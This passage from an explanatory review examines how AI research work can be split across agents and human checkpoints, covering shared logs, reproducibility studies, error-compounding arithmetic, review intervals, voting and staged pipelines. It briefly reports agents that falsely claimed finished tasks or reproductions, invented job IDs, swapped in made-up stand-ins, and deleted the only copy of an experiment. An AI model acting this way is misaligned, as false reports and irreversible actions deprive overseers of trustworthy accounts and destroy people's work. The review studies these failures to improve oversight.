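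The index lists each file's purpose and which agents may read or write it. The system keeps the current and earlier versions of plans and analyses. Agents edit the code directly but may only add to the two logs. One log records coding decisions, unsolved problems and departures from the original analysis, and the other records experimental runs, scores, failures and their likely causes. The coordinator reads only short summaries, so it doesn't have to hold the whole project in its working memory. In one 23-hour run, AiScientist completed 74 experiment cycles on an insult-detection task without human help.

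Chen and colleagues then measured the effect of removing the shared files, using GLM-5 as the underlying model. On PaperBench, where agents rebuild published papers from scratch and earn points for each part they reproduce, the average score fell from 33.7 to 27.3. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 machine-learning competitions, the share of attempts that won a medal fell from 81.8% to 50%.

Without the files, the agents still submitted valid entries and won about as many bronze medals, but they won fewer silver and gold. The files apparently helped little with the first working version and much more with the rounds of improvement that followed. Short sessions would also create the most handoffs in those later rounds.

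The size of the drop is partly specific to AiScientist, whose specialists depend on the files to communicate. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5 without this file system, scored 29.5 on PaperBench and won medals in 68% of attempts, though its underlying model was different. Chen and colleagues also removed all the files together, so we can't tell whether losing the plans or losing the logs caused more of the drop. The experiment also didn't require a human to read any of the files.

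### Whether to record the dead ends

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, tested whether a record of failures saves the next worker from repeating them, using five open-ended machine-learning tasks. All the agents received a working solution to improve. Some also received a record of earlier agents' failed and partly successful attempts, while the others received a write-up in the style of a published paper.

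With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent with the record made a useful first move sooner on every task. On one task, it began building a library of ready-made code after nine minutes, while the agent without the record pursued a similar idea only after more than six hours. On another task, the agent without the record tried a method after 19 minutes, saw it fail, and tried it again after 350 minutes because it had lost track of the first attempt.

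But on two of the five tasks, the agent without the record finished ahead. On one, it compressed the input into 8-bit numbers, a method that wasn't in the record, while the other agent stuck with the design the record recommended. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the record on both tasks. Five tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but Liu and colleagues suggest noting which model produced each failure, so that a stronger model can discount it. For the same reason, the sycophancy team should record why it dropped the smaller learning rate, since a bare "failed" could stop anyone from returning to it.

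### Papers as handoffs

A published paper passes context to strangers, and researchers usually write it more carefully than their daily notes. For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff tried to implement 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at their authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). Success usually meant confirming at least three-quarters of a paper's claims.

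Raff also wrote to the authors about 50 of the papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied and one of the other 24. *Position* (2026) still cites this result as showing that reproducibility rises to 85% when the authors help.

The difference is very large, but the replies may not account for all of it. Raff notes that getting a reply may also have increased the motivation to keep trying, and authors who answer questions may have clearer methods or better records. One person also made all the attempts. The papers weren't typical either, since Raff often wrote to authors because something was missing or unclear. Raff succeeded with 23 of these 50 papers (46%) and, subtracting them from the totals, 139 of the other 205 (68%).

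Working from memory, Raff lists ambiguous notation, missing steps and unstated settings among the main reasons for failing to reproduce papers. Some of those settings looked minor but greatly affected the results. Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a cluster, despite having access to one, and suspects that papers may leave out necessary details of how the machines were organised.

In newer work, Liu and colleagues found similar gaps when they compared 23 papers with 8,921 requirements that experts had drawn up for reproducing them. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements. Missing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) made up about a quarter of the gaps.

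Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, asked four AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 recent papers. For papers released with code, data and trained weights, the best agent succeeded on 41%. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when it didn't have the authors' code. The three groups contained different papers, so missing code may not explain the whole drop. Salunkhe and colleagues didn't test any Claude, GPT or Gemini models, which might do considerably better.

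The agents' most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 runs, was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild something checked it before spending compute on the full experiment. A few trusted intermediate numbers are therefore among the most useful things to hand over to the next session. A claim of success is less useful by itself. An agent built on MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successful reproductions, but an automated auditor confirmed only 10 of its runs.

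In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) asked paper authors to write down some of the missing context in advance. For each figure or table, the authors listed the command that produces it, the expected result and running time, and anything that others couldn't reproduce. An AI agent then checked 133 figures and tables from 36 papers.

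Dong and colleagues repeated the audit on ten of the papers, with completed and with blank checklists, to see whether the authors' answers mattered. The answers clearly changed the agent's judgments. The agent requested a clarification or repair in 58% of its assessments with the answers and in 72% without them. Fewer requests aren't necessarily better, since an agent could accept an author's excuse too easily, and the comparison had no answer key.

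Even with the checklists, reviewers sent the authors 20 requests. They closed all of them after replies and further checks, some without a full reproduction. In one case, a reviewer only needed to know which configuration and label files went with a demonstration. The author answered within six hours, and the reviewer confirmed the files and ran the demonstration with minor adjustments.

### Who pays for the reading

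The easiest context to record is what the software already has: commands, settings, random seeds, data versions, outputs and error messages. Reasons are also easy to record at the time. A note such as "Dropped the smaller learning rate because the run crashed; never tested" takes a few seconds to type, but a month later nobody may remember the reason. Liu and colleagues propose a background tool that extracts such decisions from the conversation between a researcher and an agent. Context that people don't realise they are relying on is harder to record, because they first have to notice that it is missing. The first sign may be a newcomer's failed run.

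A log that saves an agent work can be slow for a person to read. In the Qwen handoffs, KC and Budathoki found that the full log made the second agent's first prompt 12 times as long but halved the total text it processed, because the agent avoided repeating work. The log added about 80,000 characters to the prompt, or roughly 13,000 words, which would take a person about 55 minutes to read at 240 words per minute. The structured notes added fewer than 500 words, or about two minutes of reading.

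A human checker has to do this reading at every checkpoint before starting to judge the work. The reading time counts toward c, the checking time in the inequality for whether splitting a project saves anything. With 12 checkpoints and a new checker each time, reading takes 24 minutes in total with notes like these and 11 hours with full logs. Most people would choose the notes, but then they depend on what the agent included. A checker has no reason to ask about the wrong validation file if the notes don't mention it.

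Another agent could search the full log for answers to the checker's questions, but somebody still has to know what to ask. If the same person checks every step, knowing what to ask is easier and there is less to read, because that person only has to catch up on what has changed. But that person then has to keep track of the context of the whole project.

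## How errors build up between human checks

Suppose a new colleague on the sycophancy team uses the baseline score from the wrong validation file, and the person at the next checkpoint doesn't notice. Every later comparison with the baseline will then be wrong. A mistake like this, which passes a checkpoint unnoticed, is an escaped error. We can estimate how much checks can help with some arithmetic, and experiments on agents show where those estimates are wrong.

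### Fifty steps at 98%

In the simplest model, a project is a chain of steps that must all be right. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right will therefore get 50 in a row right about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

Now let a person check the work after every ten steps. A block of ten is right with probability 0.98¹⁰ = 0.817 and wrong with probability 0.183. Suppose the person accepts every good block and rejects 80% of the bad ones, and the agent redoes each rejected block until the person accepts it. On any attempt, the person accepts a good block with probability 0.817 and a bad one with probability 0.2 × 0.183 = 0.037. An accepted block is therefore right with probability

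0.817 / (0.817 + 0.037) = 0.957,

and all five blocks are right with probability 0.957⁵, or about 80%. Each block takes 1/(0.817 + 0.037) = 1.17 attempts on average, so the project takes about 59 steps of work instead of 50. The same calculation works for other ways of checking:

| When the person checks | Share of bad work caught | Chance that the whole project is right | Average steps of work |
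|---|---|---|---|
| Never | none | 36% | 50 |
| Once, at the end | 80% | 74% | 102 |
| After every ten steps | 80% | 80% | 59 |
| After every step | 80% | 82% | 51 |
| After every ten steps | 95% | 95% | 61 |

A single check at the end already raises the success rate to 74%, but it doubles the work because each rejection sends the agent back to the first step. Going from five checks to fifty adds only two percentage points, because the agent still makes about one mistake per 50 steps and the checks still miss a fifth of them. Catching 95% of mistakes instead of 80% helps far more than adding checks. Splitting the work therefore improves the result mainly if short pieces are easier to check well, and this model doesn't include that effect.

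It also assumes that every step is equally hard, that mistakes are independent, and that a single mistake spoils the whole project. It assumes that the checker catches every kind of mistake equally well and never rejects good work. Finally, it assumes that the agent can undo anything it did in a rejected block, and that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first.

The assumption about new attempts matters. If the agent makes the same mistake every time it redoes a block, the checker will keep rejecting the block until they miss the mistake, after five attempts on average. The success rate then falls back to 36%, with a lot of extra work. To avoid this, somebody has to change the instructions or take over after a second rejection.

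### The best interval between checks

How long should an agent work before somebody looks? Say it makes r mistakes per hour on average, each review takes c hours, and there is a review after every t hours of work. Suppose also that a review always finds the mistake, and that the agent must then redo everything it did after making it. A mistake is equally likely at any point between two reviews, so it wastes t/2 hours on average. For each hour of work, reviewing and redoing together cost

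c/t + rt/2

hours. Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, −c/t² + r/2, is zero, which gives

t = √(2c/r).

With 15-minute reviews (c = 0.25) and one mistake every ten hours (r = 0.1), the best interval between reviews is about 2.2 hours. The overhead is then about 22%, split evenly between reviews and redone work. Engineers use the same formula to decide how often a long-running program should save its progress.

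If each review catches only half the mistakes, but later reviews can catch those missed earlier, a mistake lasts one extra interval on average and wastes 1.5t hours instead of 0.5t. The best interval becomes √(c/(1.5r)), or about 1.3 hours, and the overhead rises to about 39%. So a less reliable reviewer should check more often, as long as the misses are random. Extra reviews won't find a kind of mistake that the reviewer can't recognise.

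The formula is an approximation that works when there is seldom more than one mistake between reviews. The exact interval isn't critical. In the first example, checking every 4.5 hours, twice the best interval, raises the overhead only from 22% to 28%. Because the formula uses a square root, an agent that makes a quarter as many mistakes should work only twice as long between reviews.

The term c includes only the fixed time each review takes, such as the time to recall what the project is about. Reading time that grows with the amount of new work is left out because its total is the same however the team divides the work. The formula also counts an hour of the reviewer's time the same as an hour of the agent's. If the reviewer's hour is worth ten times as much, c is effectively 2.5 and the best interval is about seven hours. Waiting for a reviewer also lengthens the best interval.

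### Whether mistakes are independent

The compounding formula does fairly well on average. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes of decline across 10,664 agent runs of different lengths. A constant chance of failure per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Most of the others showed a cliff, with nearly perfect work up to some length and then a sudden drop. Splitting should work well in those cases if the agent can start each block afresh, because blocks shorter than that length would almost always succeed.

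But an average curve doesn't show what happens inside a run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual steps in 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, carried out tasks in a computer terminal or analysed bioinformatics data. People marked the first mistake in each run and, for software and terminal work, labelled every step as right or wrong. They judged each step by what the agent could have known at the time.

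Agents were 11 to 14 times as likely to get a step wrong after a wrong step as after a right one. The error rate rose from 3.0% to 40.4% in software work and from 5.3% to 58.1% in terminal work. Once an agent had made a mistake, it went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs.

At the software rates, about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If those mistakes were independent, 25% of 28-step runs would be free of them. Because mistakes cluster, about 43% are. Assuming independence therefore underestimates both an agent's chance of avoiding mistakes altogether and the chance of further mistakes after the first.

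Rahman and colleagues conclude that one error makes the next more likely. The step labels alone don't prove this, because some runs may be much harder than others. If 95% of steps came from runs with a 2% error rate, 5% came from runs with a 60% error rate, and mistakes within each run were independent, a step across all the runs would be wrong about 3% of the time after a right step and 38% after a wrong one. That is almost the pattern in the software data. In that case, the team should give up on the hopeless runs early instead of patching each mistake.

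There is also some evidence that mistakes cause further mistakes. AI judges attributed 42% of the mistakes in the first third of a run to earlier mistakes, compared with 61% of those in the last third.

### When agents recover

Whether agents recovered from their mistakes depended heavily on feedback from the environment. In software work, agents overlooked their own mistakes 76% of the time but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed many of them. In terminal work, agents usually noticed a problem but had less feedback to confirm a fix, and they solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues treat this contrast as suggestive because it relies on smaller samples.

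*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of long agent tasks, reports that self-correction doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning without outside information. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared failed runs and found that newer agents adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that didn't work. The newer agents still struggled when feedback was unclear.

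An experiment loop contains both situations. When a training script crashes, the agent knows at once that something is wrong, and a successful restart confirms the repair. A silent failure gives neither signal, so agents may recover from it about as badly as they did in the terminal tasks. This is a guess, because none of the three kinds of task was research on training models.

Checking only the end of a run isn't enough, because the last step looked right by itself in 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs. A passing result can also hide irreversible damage. In one run that the benchmark counted as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. A human check after the deletion comes too late, so somebody has to approve such actions beforehand or block them.

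### Finding the first mistake

Perhaps another AI can show people where to look when they can't read every step. Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of the runs into TRAVERSE, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find the first mistake. The best of the six models they tested found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. The best result in bioinformatics was 63.2%, but those runs were much shorter and only 38 of them had failed. Newer models may do better, but accuracy fell on longer runs, where people need the most help.

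Sometimes it is enough to know roughly where the first mistake occurred. GPT-5.5 located it to within three steps in 48.7% of the failed software runs. It was better at recognising that a run had failed, and flagged 82% of the failed runs, close to the 80% in the 50-step example. But it also flagged about 55% of the successful runs as failures.

False alarms this frequent add a lot of work. If a checker had these rates for blocks of ten steps, the 50-step project would need about 124 steps of work instead of 59, and it would succeed about 65% of the time instead of 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error, missing about two-thirds of the failed software runs.

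A model trained for the job did better. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on the labelled steps, then used it to choose among five attempts at each of 89 terminal tasks. The success rate rose from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. Choosing among attempts is an easier task for a checker because it only has to rank complete attempts, without finding or explaining the mistake.

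### Where errors enter, and why a restart may not help

When human checks are evenly spaced, the first may be more useful than later ones. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failures in systems where several agents worked together on question answering or programming. They had Claude read each run and record the earliest fault that led to the failure. In one set of 88 runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the failure appeared after another 67% of the run.

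With a constant error rate of 7% per step, half the failed 50-step runs would contain a mistake by the tenth step, so early faults don't necessarily mean that agents are worse at the beginning. Either way, a mistake in the plan or in an early assumption has the most time to spread. In the example, the sycophancy team should probably check the validation file before the agent launches its first comparison.

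In 72% of the failures, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the failures, but no response fully removed the underlying fault. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept relying on the false assumption behind the error.

The 50-step model assumes that the agent can go back to the start of a block and try again. Wang and colleagues judge that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failures. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. A checker who rejects a block may therefore also have to change the instructions for it.

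These are judgments about what would have helped, and nobody reran the agents to test them. An AI also did the annotation. In 59% of the runs with both labels, it placed the earliest fault within one step of the mistake that people had marked as decisive. Some disagreement is to be expected, since these can be different steps.

### Time horizons and half-lives

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself works.

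METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not treat work as long just because there is a lot of it, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A long time horizon is therefore direct evidence that an agent can do some work that is hard to split.

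These horizons have grown quickly. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR then added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

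The models did much worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

What happens on tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

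2^(−t/h).

The horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 40-hour half-life would complete an 80-hour task 25% of the time. It would reach 80% reliability on tasks of about 13 hours and 99% on tasks of about 35 minutes. Its error rate would be about 0.017 per hour of human work, so if each review took 15 minutes, the best interval between reviews would be about 5.4 hours' worth of work. That is far shorter than the 40-hour horizon because the agent would fail half of all 40-hour tasks.

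Ord took the good fit as a sign that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People in the same data did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, perhaps because they corrected more of their mistakes.

A constant failure rate per minute of human task time doesn't fully fit the data. It predicts that an AI's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is about three times shorter than its 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it was four to six times shorter. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes, so longer tasks aren't always riskier.

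### Do agents become safer as a task goes on?

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the hypothesis that agents fail at a constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve with an extra parameter, k, which equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is below 1 if the rate falls during a task. The fitted k was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about two minutes, rather than the 35 minutes implied by a constant rate. Another curve fits about equally well but gives a far longer 99% horizon, and Ord calls these estimates deeply uncertain.

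If the failure rate fell during a task, reviewers could check less often as the work progressed. But the same curve can appear when the rate is constant within each task and differs between tasks. Suppose an agent fails at a rate of 1% per minute on half the tasks and 10% per minute on the other half. It completes 64% of ten-minute tasks and 34% of forty-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same constant rate, 64% at ten minutes would mean only 16% at forty. The average failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

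*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that ordinary time-horizon curves can't be used to distinguish these explanations, and shows how repeated runs can help. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task. If the rate rises during a task, the two one-hour successes are more likely, because the second hour of the two-hour task is riskier than another run of the one-hour task.

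For five leading models in METR's older data, two successes were more likely than a constant failure rate predicts. This is evidence against a falling rate and suggests that risk may rise as a task goes on. In newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao notes that the pattern could also arise because human time is only a loose measure of difficulty. Settling the question would require testing the same task at several lengths, and METR's data don't include such tests.

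METR reports that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, it would fail half of all first attempts, and a second attempt would succeed after only one in six of those failures. A project plan that relies on redoing rejected blocks should allow for most second attempts failing too.

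### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a long chain of steps can be extremely reliable if each step is tiny and several agents do it independently. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, in which the player moves disks one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

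MAKER gives every move to a new agent, which receives a general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the new position. Several copies of the model answer the same question, and the system accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

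1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For a step that is right 98% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the error rate from 2% to about 0.00085%. The chance of getting all 50 steps of the earlier project right would then be 99.96%, with a little over three times the computation and no human checks. In the puzzle, MAKER used the small model GPT-4.1-mini with a three-vote lead and made no mistakes. It also threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

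This is the best result so far for factored cognition, the strictest form of splitting. It also satisfies every condition for a good subtask. The position of the disks contains all the context that the next worker needs, so a handoff loses nothing. Everyone knows what counts as a step, and the strategy is settled in advance. (An ordinary program can solve the puzzle too, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, but they wanted to test whether language models could carry out a very long procedure.)

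### Why voting needs answers that can be checked

Voting works in the puzzle because each step has one right answer in a fixed format, so a program can check whether agents proposed the same move and count the votes. If three agents each write a paragraph explaining why accuracy fell, a program has no obvious way to count votes. Another model could group similar explanations, but it could make mistakes, and several different explanations might be partly right.

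Longer answers cause a similar problem even when they are exact. With 98% accuracy per step, giving each agent ten moves instead of one raises MAKER's cost by roughly 20%. Giving it 500 moves multiplies the cost by more than 20,000, because two complete sequences almost never match.

For voting to improve accuracy, the right answer must also be more common than any wrong one. If agents get a step right only 40% of the time and otherwise all make the same mistake, requiring a three-vote lead reduces accuracy to 23%, and requiring a ten-vote lead reduces it to under 2%. A check against the facts would expose the mistake, which counting votes can't do because it measures only agreement.

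Mistakes in the puzzle were nearly independent. When GPT-4.1-mini did the same 10,000 sampled steps twice, it never got the same step wrong both times. But copies of a model that interpret an experiment may share blind spots, and if they all read the wrong validation file, they will agree on the wrong baseline.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and their system, MAKER, only carries out plans. They have also tried letting agents propose and vote on ways to split a problem, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. But they leave open whether some important problems can't be split this way, or can be split only at an impractical cost.

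The sycophancy team could use voting to decide whether each answer accepts a false statement, after testing the agents on examples that people have labelled. It could also use voting to extract settings from a log. To decide whether 2,000 polite corrections caused the drop in accuracy, the team couldn't safely rely on a vote and would need the training run with 2,000 examples of the old kind.

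## Dividing an experiment into stages with fixed outputs

A laboratory that runs many similar experiments doesn't have to invent new subtasks each time. It can divide every experiment into the same stages and decide in advance what each stage receives, what it must produce and which test the product has to pass before the next stage begins. For the sycophancy team, this acceptance test might differ from stage to stage as follows:

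| Stage | Input | Output | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 2,000 draft corrections | A training file | Every example has the usual format, and the model learns from its end marker |
| Training | The training file and settings | Three models, one per seed | All three runs finish, and the loss on held-out examples falls |
| Evaluation | The models and two sets of questions | Two scores per model | The same script reproduces the baseline's known scores |
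| Analysis | The scores | A comparison with the baseline | A second person gets the same averages from the raw scores |

Fixed stages save time on specification. If specifying a stage and writing its test takes an hour, and the team reuses both for 30 experiments, that averages two minutes per experiment.

But the team has to know beforehand what can go wrong. The first test would catch the missing end marker only because the team has already seen that fault. The table also doesn't cover what to do if accuracy on ordinary questions drops by five points. Somebody has to interpret that result and perhaps send the work back to an earlier stage.

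### Meta's five stages

*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind at Meta. Companies like Meta rank ads with dozens of models that predict, for example, whether someone will click. Trying one idea on one model takes a senior engineer days to weeks, so engineers never try most combinations of idea and model.

A-MLE uses a single agent that keeps the context of the whole session, unlike AiScientist, whose specialists communicate through shared files. A-MLE's agent works through five stages, with a checkpoint at each boundary.

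| Stage | What the agent does | What the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis generation | Proposes a few techniques, with a reason for each | Approves a hypothesis or substitutes another |
| Exploration strategy | Plans which experiments to run and in what order | Confirms the experiments and their compute |
| Experiment execution | Edits the code, launches training and deals with failed runs | Nothing until the results have statistics |
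| Result analysis | Tests significance, ranks the candidates and writes a proposal | Confirms the results and statistics, then revises the proposal |
| Shared knowledge | Records what worked, for use on other models | Can review the record like any change to code |

The stages form a loop because the agent can take its ranked candidates back to the strategy stage for another round. It also reruns an experiment automatically when the results vary too much.

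Gao and colleagues illustrate the value of the checkpoints with an engineer who, before training starts, catches a code change based on something the agent made up. But none of the four reviews they list takes place between the code edit and the launch. At that point the agent runs type checks, unit tests and a short trial run, and Gao and colleagues credit such automatic checks with catching calls to functions that don't exist. The acceptance test therefore seems to do more than the reviewer to catch this kind of error.

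### A-MLE's results and failures

A test of basic operations gives the clearest figures. It asked single-step questions about one model's training settings, evaluation and infrastructure. A-MLE, which has a library of procedures for Meta's systems, got 68% right. A generic machine-learning agent without that knowledge got 16%, and a plain language model without machine-learning tools got 8%. A-MLE answered every question about modifying a job's settings, while the others scored below 40% on those. Each procedure in the library has a fixed input and output, so the large gap is some evidence that specifying small pieces of work well improves results.

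The system also completed all four longer tasks, one of which was to double the width of a layer, train both versions and compare them. In open-ended exploration, its best configuration reduced one experimental model's error by 2.56%, compared with 0.44% for an earlier version that pursued a single hypothesis.

Gao and colleagues give no numbers that outsiders could check for most of their other results. They report that A-MLE completed "multiple times" as many iterations per engineer-week as engineers working by hand. They also say that more of its training runs succeeded and more of its proposals passed review, but they don't disclose the rates.

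In one reported type of failure, the agent sometimes mistakes a brief infrastructure fault for divergence, in which the loss grows out of control, and abandons an idea that might have worked. This is hard for a reviewer to catch because the report just lists another failed idea. Engineers changed the retry procedure to distinguish the two cases.

The agent also promoted some candidates after a single lucky seed, but did so less often once the rule about automatic reruns was in place. Weaker language models invented training job IDs and falsely reported that they had finished tasks. The agent did poorly on recently changed models because its hypotheses still suited the old versions.

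### Checkpoints and handoffs

Gao and colleagues say the checkpoints limit the damage any one decision by the agent can do, but they attribute most of the gain in throughput to the agent's ability to move between phases without handing work to an engineer. They infer this from the smaller gain under a partly automated process, in which engineers chose the hypotheses while scripts launched and evaluated the runs.

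Both claims can be true, because a reviewer at a checkpoint doesn't take over the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one iteration takes an engineer 40 hours by hand. Scripts that save 15 of those hours raise throughput 1.6 times. An agent that does everything except four one-hour reviews raises it ten times, and even with eight such reviews the gain is fivefold. But if each of the four reviewers needs ten hours to reconstruct the project, the gain disappears. So the number of checkpoints matters less than how much each reviewer has to learn. (The measure counts only engineers' hours. An agent that waits all night for approval loses nothing by it.)

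The evidence for either claim is weak. Gao and colleagues didn't report running A-MLE without checkpoints, which would show how much damage the reviews prevent. The partly automated process also differed from A-MLE in who chose the hypotheses, so handoffs may not explain the whole difference.

Other designs use fewer reviews. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system in which the scientist steps in only between rounds of research. At that point the scientist edits or replaces the proposed hypotheses before choosing one, and can question a separate agent about the work so far.

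### Two improvements that fail together

Acceptance tests for individual stages are reliable only if a stage that passes alone also works with the others. This is often not true of machine-learning systems because their parts are entangled, which engineers summarize as "changing anything changes everything". If one input to a model changes, the best weights for all the other inputs may change too. Changing a setting such as the learning rate may also affect the rest of the model.

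A model with a single weight is enough to show the problem. Each training step moves the weight towards its best value by an amount proportional to the learning rate and to the average gradient over all the examples. Before anyone changes the setup, each step removes 60% of the remaining error. Half the examples are blank and add nothing to the gradient, so one worker deletes them, which doubles the average gradient. Another worker, who still has the old data, notices that training is slow and doubles the learning rate.

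| Changes | Share of the error that a step corrects | Size of the error after one step | Size of the error after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 1% |
| Cleaned data | 120% | 20% | 0.03% |
| Higher learning rate | 120% | 20% | 0.03% |
| Both | 240% | 140% | 538% |

Either change alone makes the weight overshoot slightly but still reach its best value faster than before, so both workers pass their tests. But both workers fixed the same problem, which was that the steps were too small. With both changes, every step overshoots so far that the error grows by 40%, and training diverges.

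Many training methods rescale their steps automatically and would avoid this clash. But a team can't list every clash in advance, and a reviewer looking at only one stage couldn't have found a mistake by either worker.

### Testing the combination

One solution is to test all the changes together as well as separately. In the example, this integration test would expose the problem at once. It also adds only one run. With five changes, a baseline run and a run for each change make six runs, and the integration test makes seven. Testing every combination would take 32.

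A failed integration test doesn't identify the cause, so the next step is usually an ablation, which removes one change at a time from the combination. In the example, removing either change fixes the problem, so the two changes cause it only in combination. The team can keep the clean data and look for a new learning rate.

Ablations can mislead when two changes have the same effect. Suppose either change alone reduces the share of false statements that the model accepts from 41% to 33%, and both together also reduce it to 33%. Removing one of them from the combination makes no difference, so a reader might conclude that neither matters. Comparing the combination with the baseline prevents this mistake, because it shows an eight-point improvement that doesn't show up in the ablations.

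Some changes pass when tested separately but never take effect in the main training process. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a system that guards against this. After its agents test a proposed change separately, a coordinating agent applies it to the main process and confirms that it is active.

All these comparisons need a stable reference. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) recommends splitting problems into steps that people can check individually, recording each step's inputs, and freezing the key metrics so that agents can't exploit them. Freezing the baseline helps in a similar way, because any difference from it must then come from the team's changes or from chance.

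Meta's system instead compares each change with the current version of the model, a rolling baseline, because other engineers keep improving the models. Suppose a change reduces the error by 0.5% compared with January's model, but by March a colleague has achieved the same gain in another way. The change would still show a 0.5% gain over the frozen January baseline but none over the rolling one. A researcher who wants to know whether the idea works needs the frozen baseline, while a company deciding whether to launch it needs the rolling one. Gao and colleagues report that such changes in the baseline still sometimes erase a gain.

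The write-up can also fail to match the experiment. According to *Scientist One*, a Google paper about a research system, papers by AI agents routinely describe methods that don't match the code or give scores on the wrong scale. Its remedy is to link every claim to the evidence for it. In *Research with AI Agents*, Lotz and Wenzel (2026) think that a system built from validated modules can be easier to validate, provided people can trace how the modules combine.

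These methods answer much of the objection, but they need someone who understands more than one stage. For example, the worker who cleaned the data can't tell from a diverging loss that a colleague has doubled the learning rate.

### Scores on parts and scores on wholes

If entanglement were severe, agents would do much worse on whole experiments than their success on the parts suggests. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 tasks built from 51 published AI papers. An agent received a research question, an outline of the method and incomplete code. It had to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion.

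Agents scored 20 to 35% on single aspects such as design or implementation, but the best of them produced a complete, correct and working experiment only 0.5% of the time. The average score across agents was 20.6% when they only had to avoid cheating, 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be right, 0.4% when the implementation also had to be correct, and 0.2% when the code also had to run.

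The compounding formula can explain most of this drop, so the drop is not strong evidence that parts that work separately fail when combined. If four independent parts each succeed 30% of the time, all four succeed together only 0.8% of the time. The scores also measure different things. An agent that meets a fifth of the design criteria on every task scores 20% for design without designing any experiment correctly.

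The benchmark does show that a stage's own test can be weak. Some agents reached plausible conclusions without a valid experiment to support them, and code that replaced the real method with made-up stand-ins sometimes ran without errors. A reviewer who checked only that the code ran, or only that the conclusion sounded sensible, would have approved this work.

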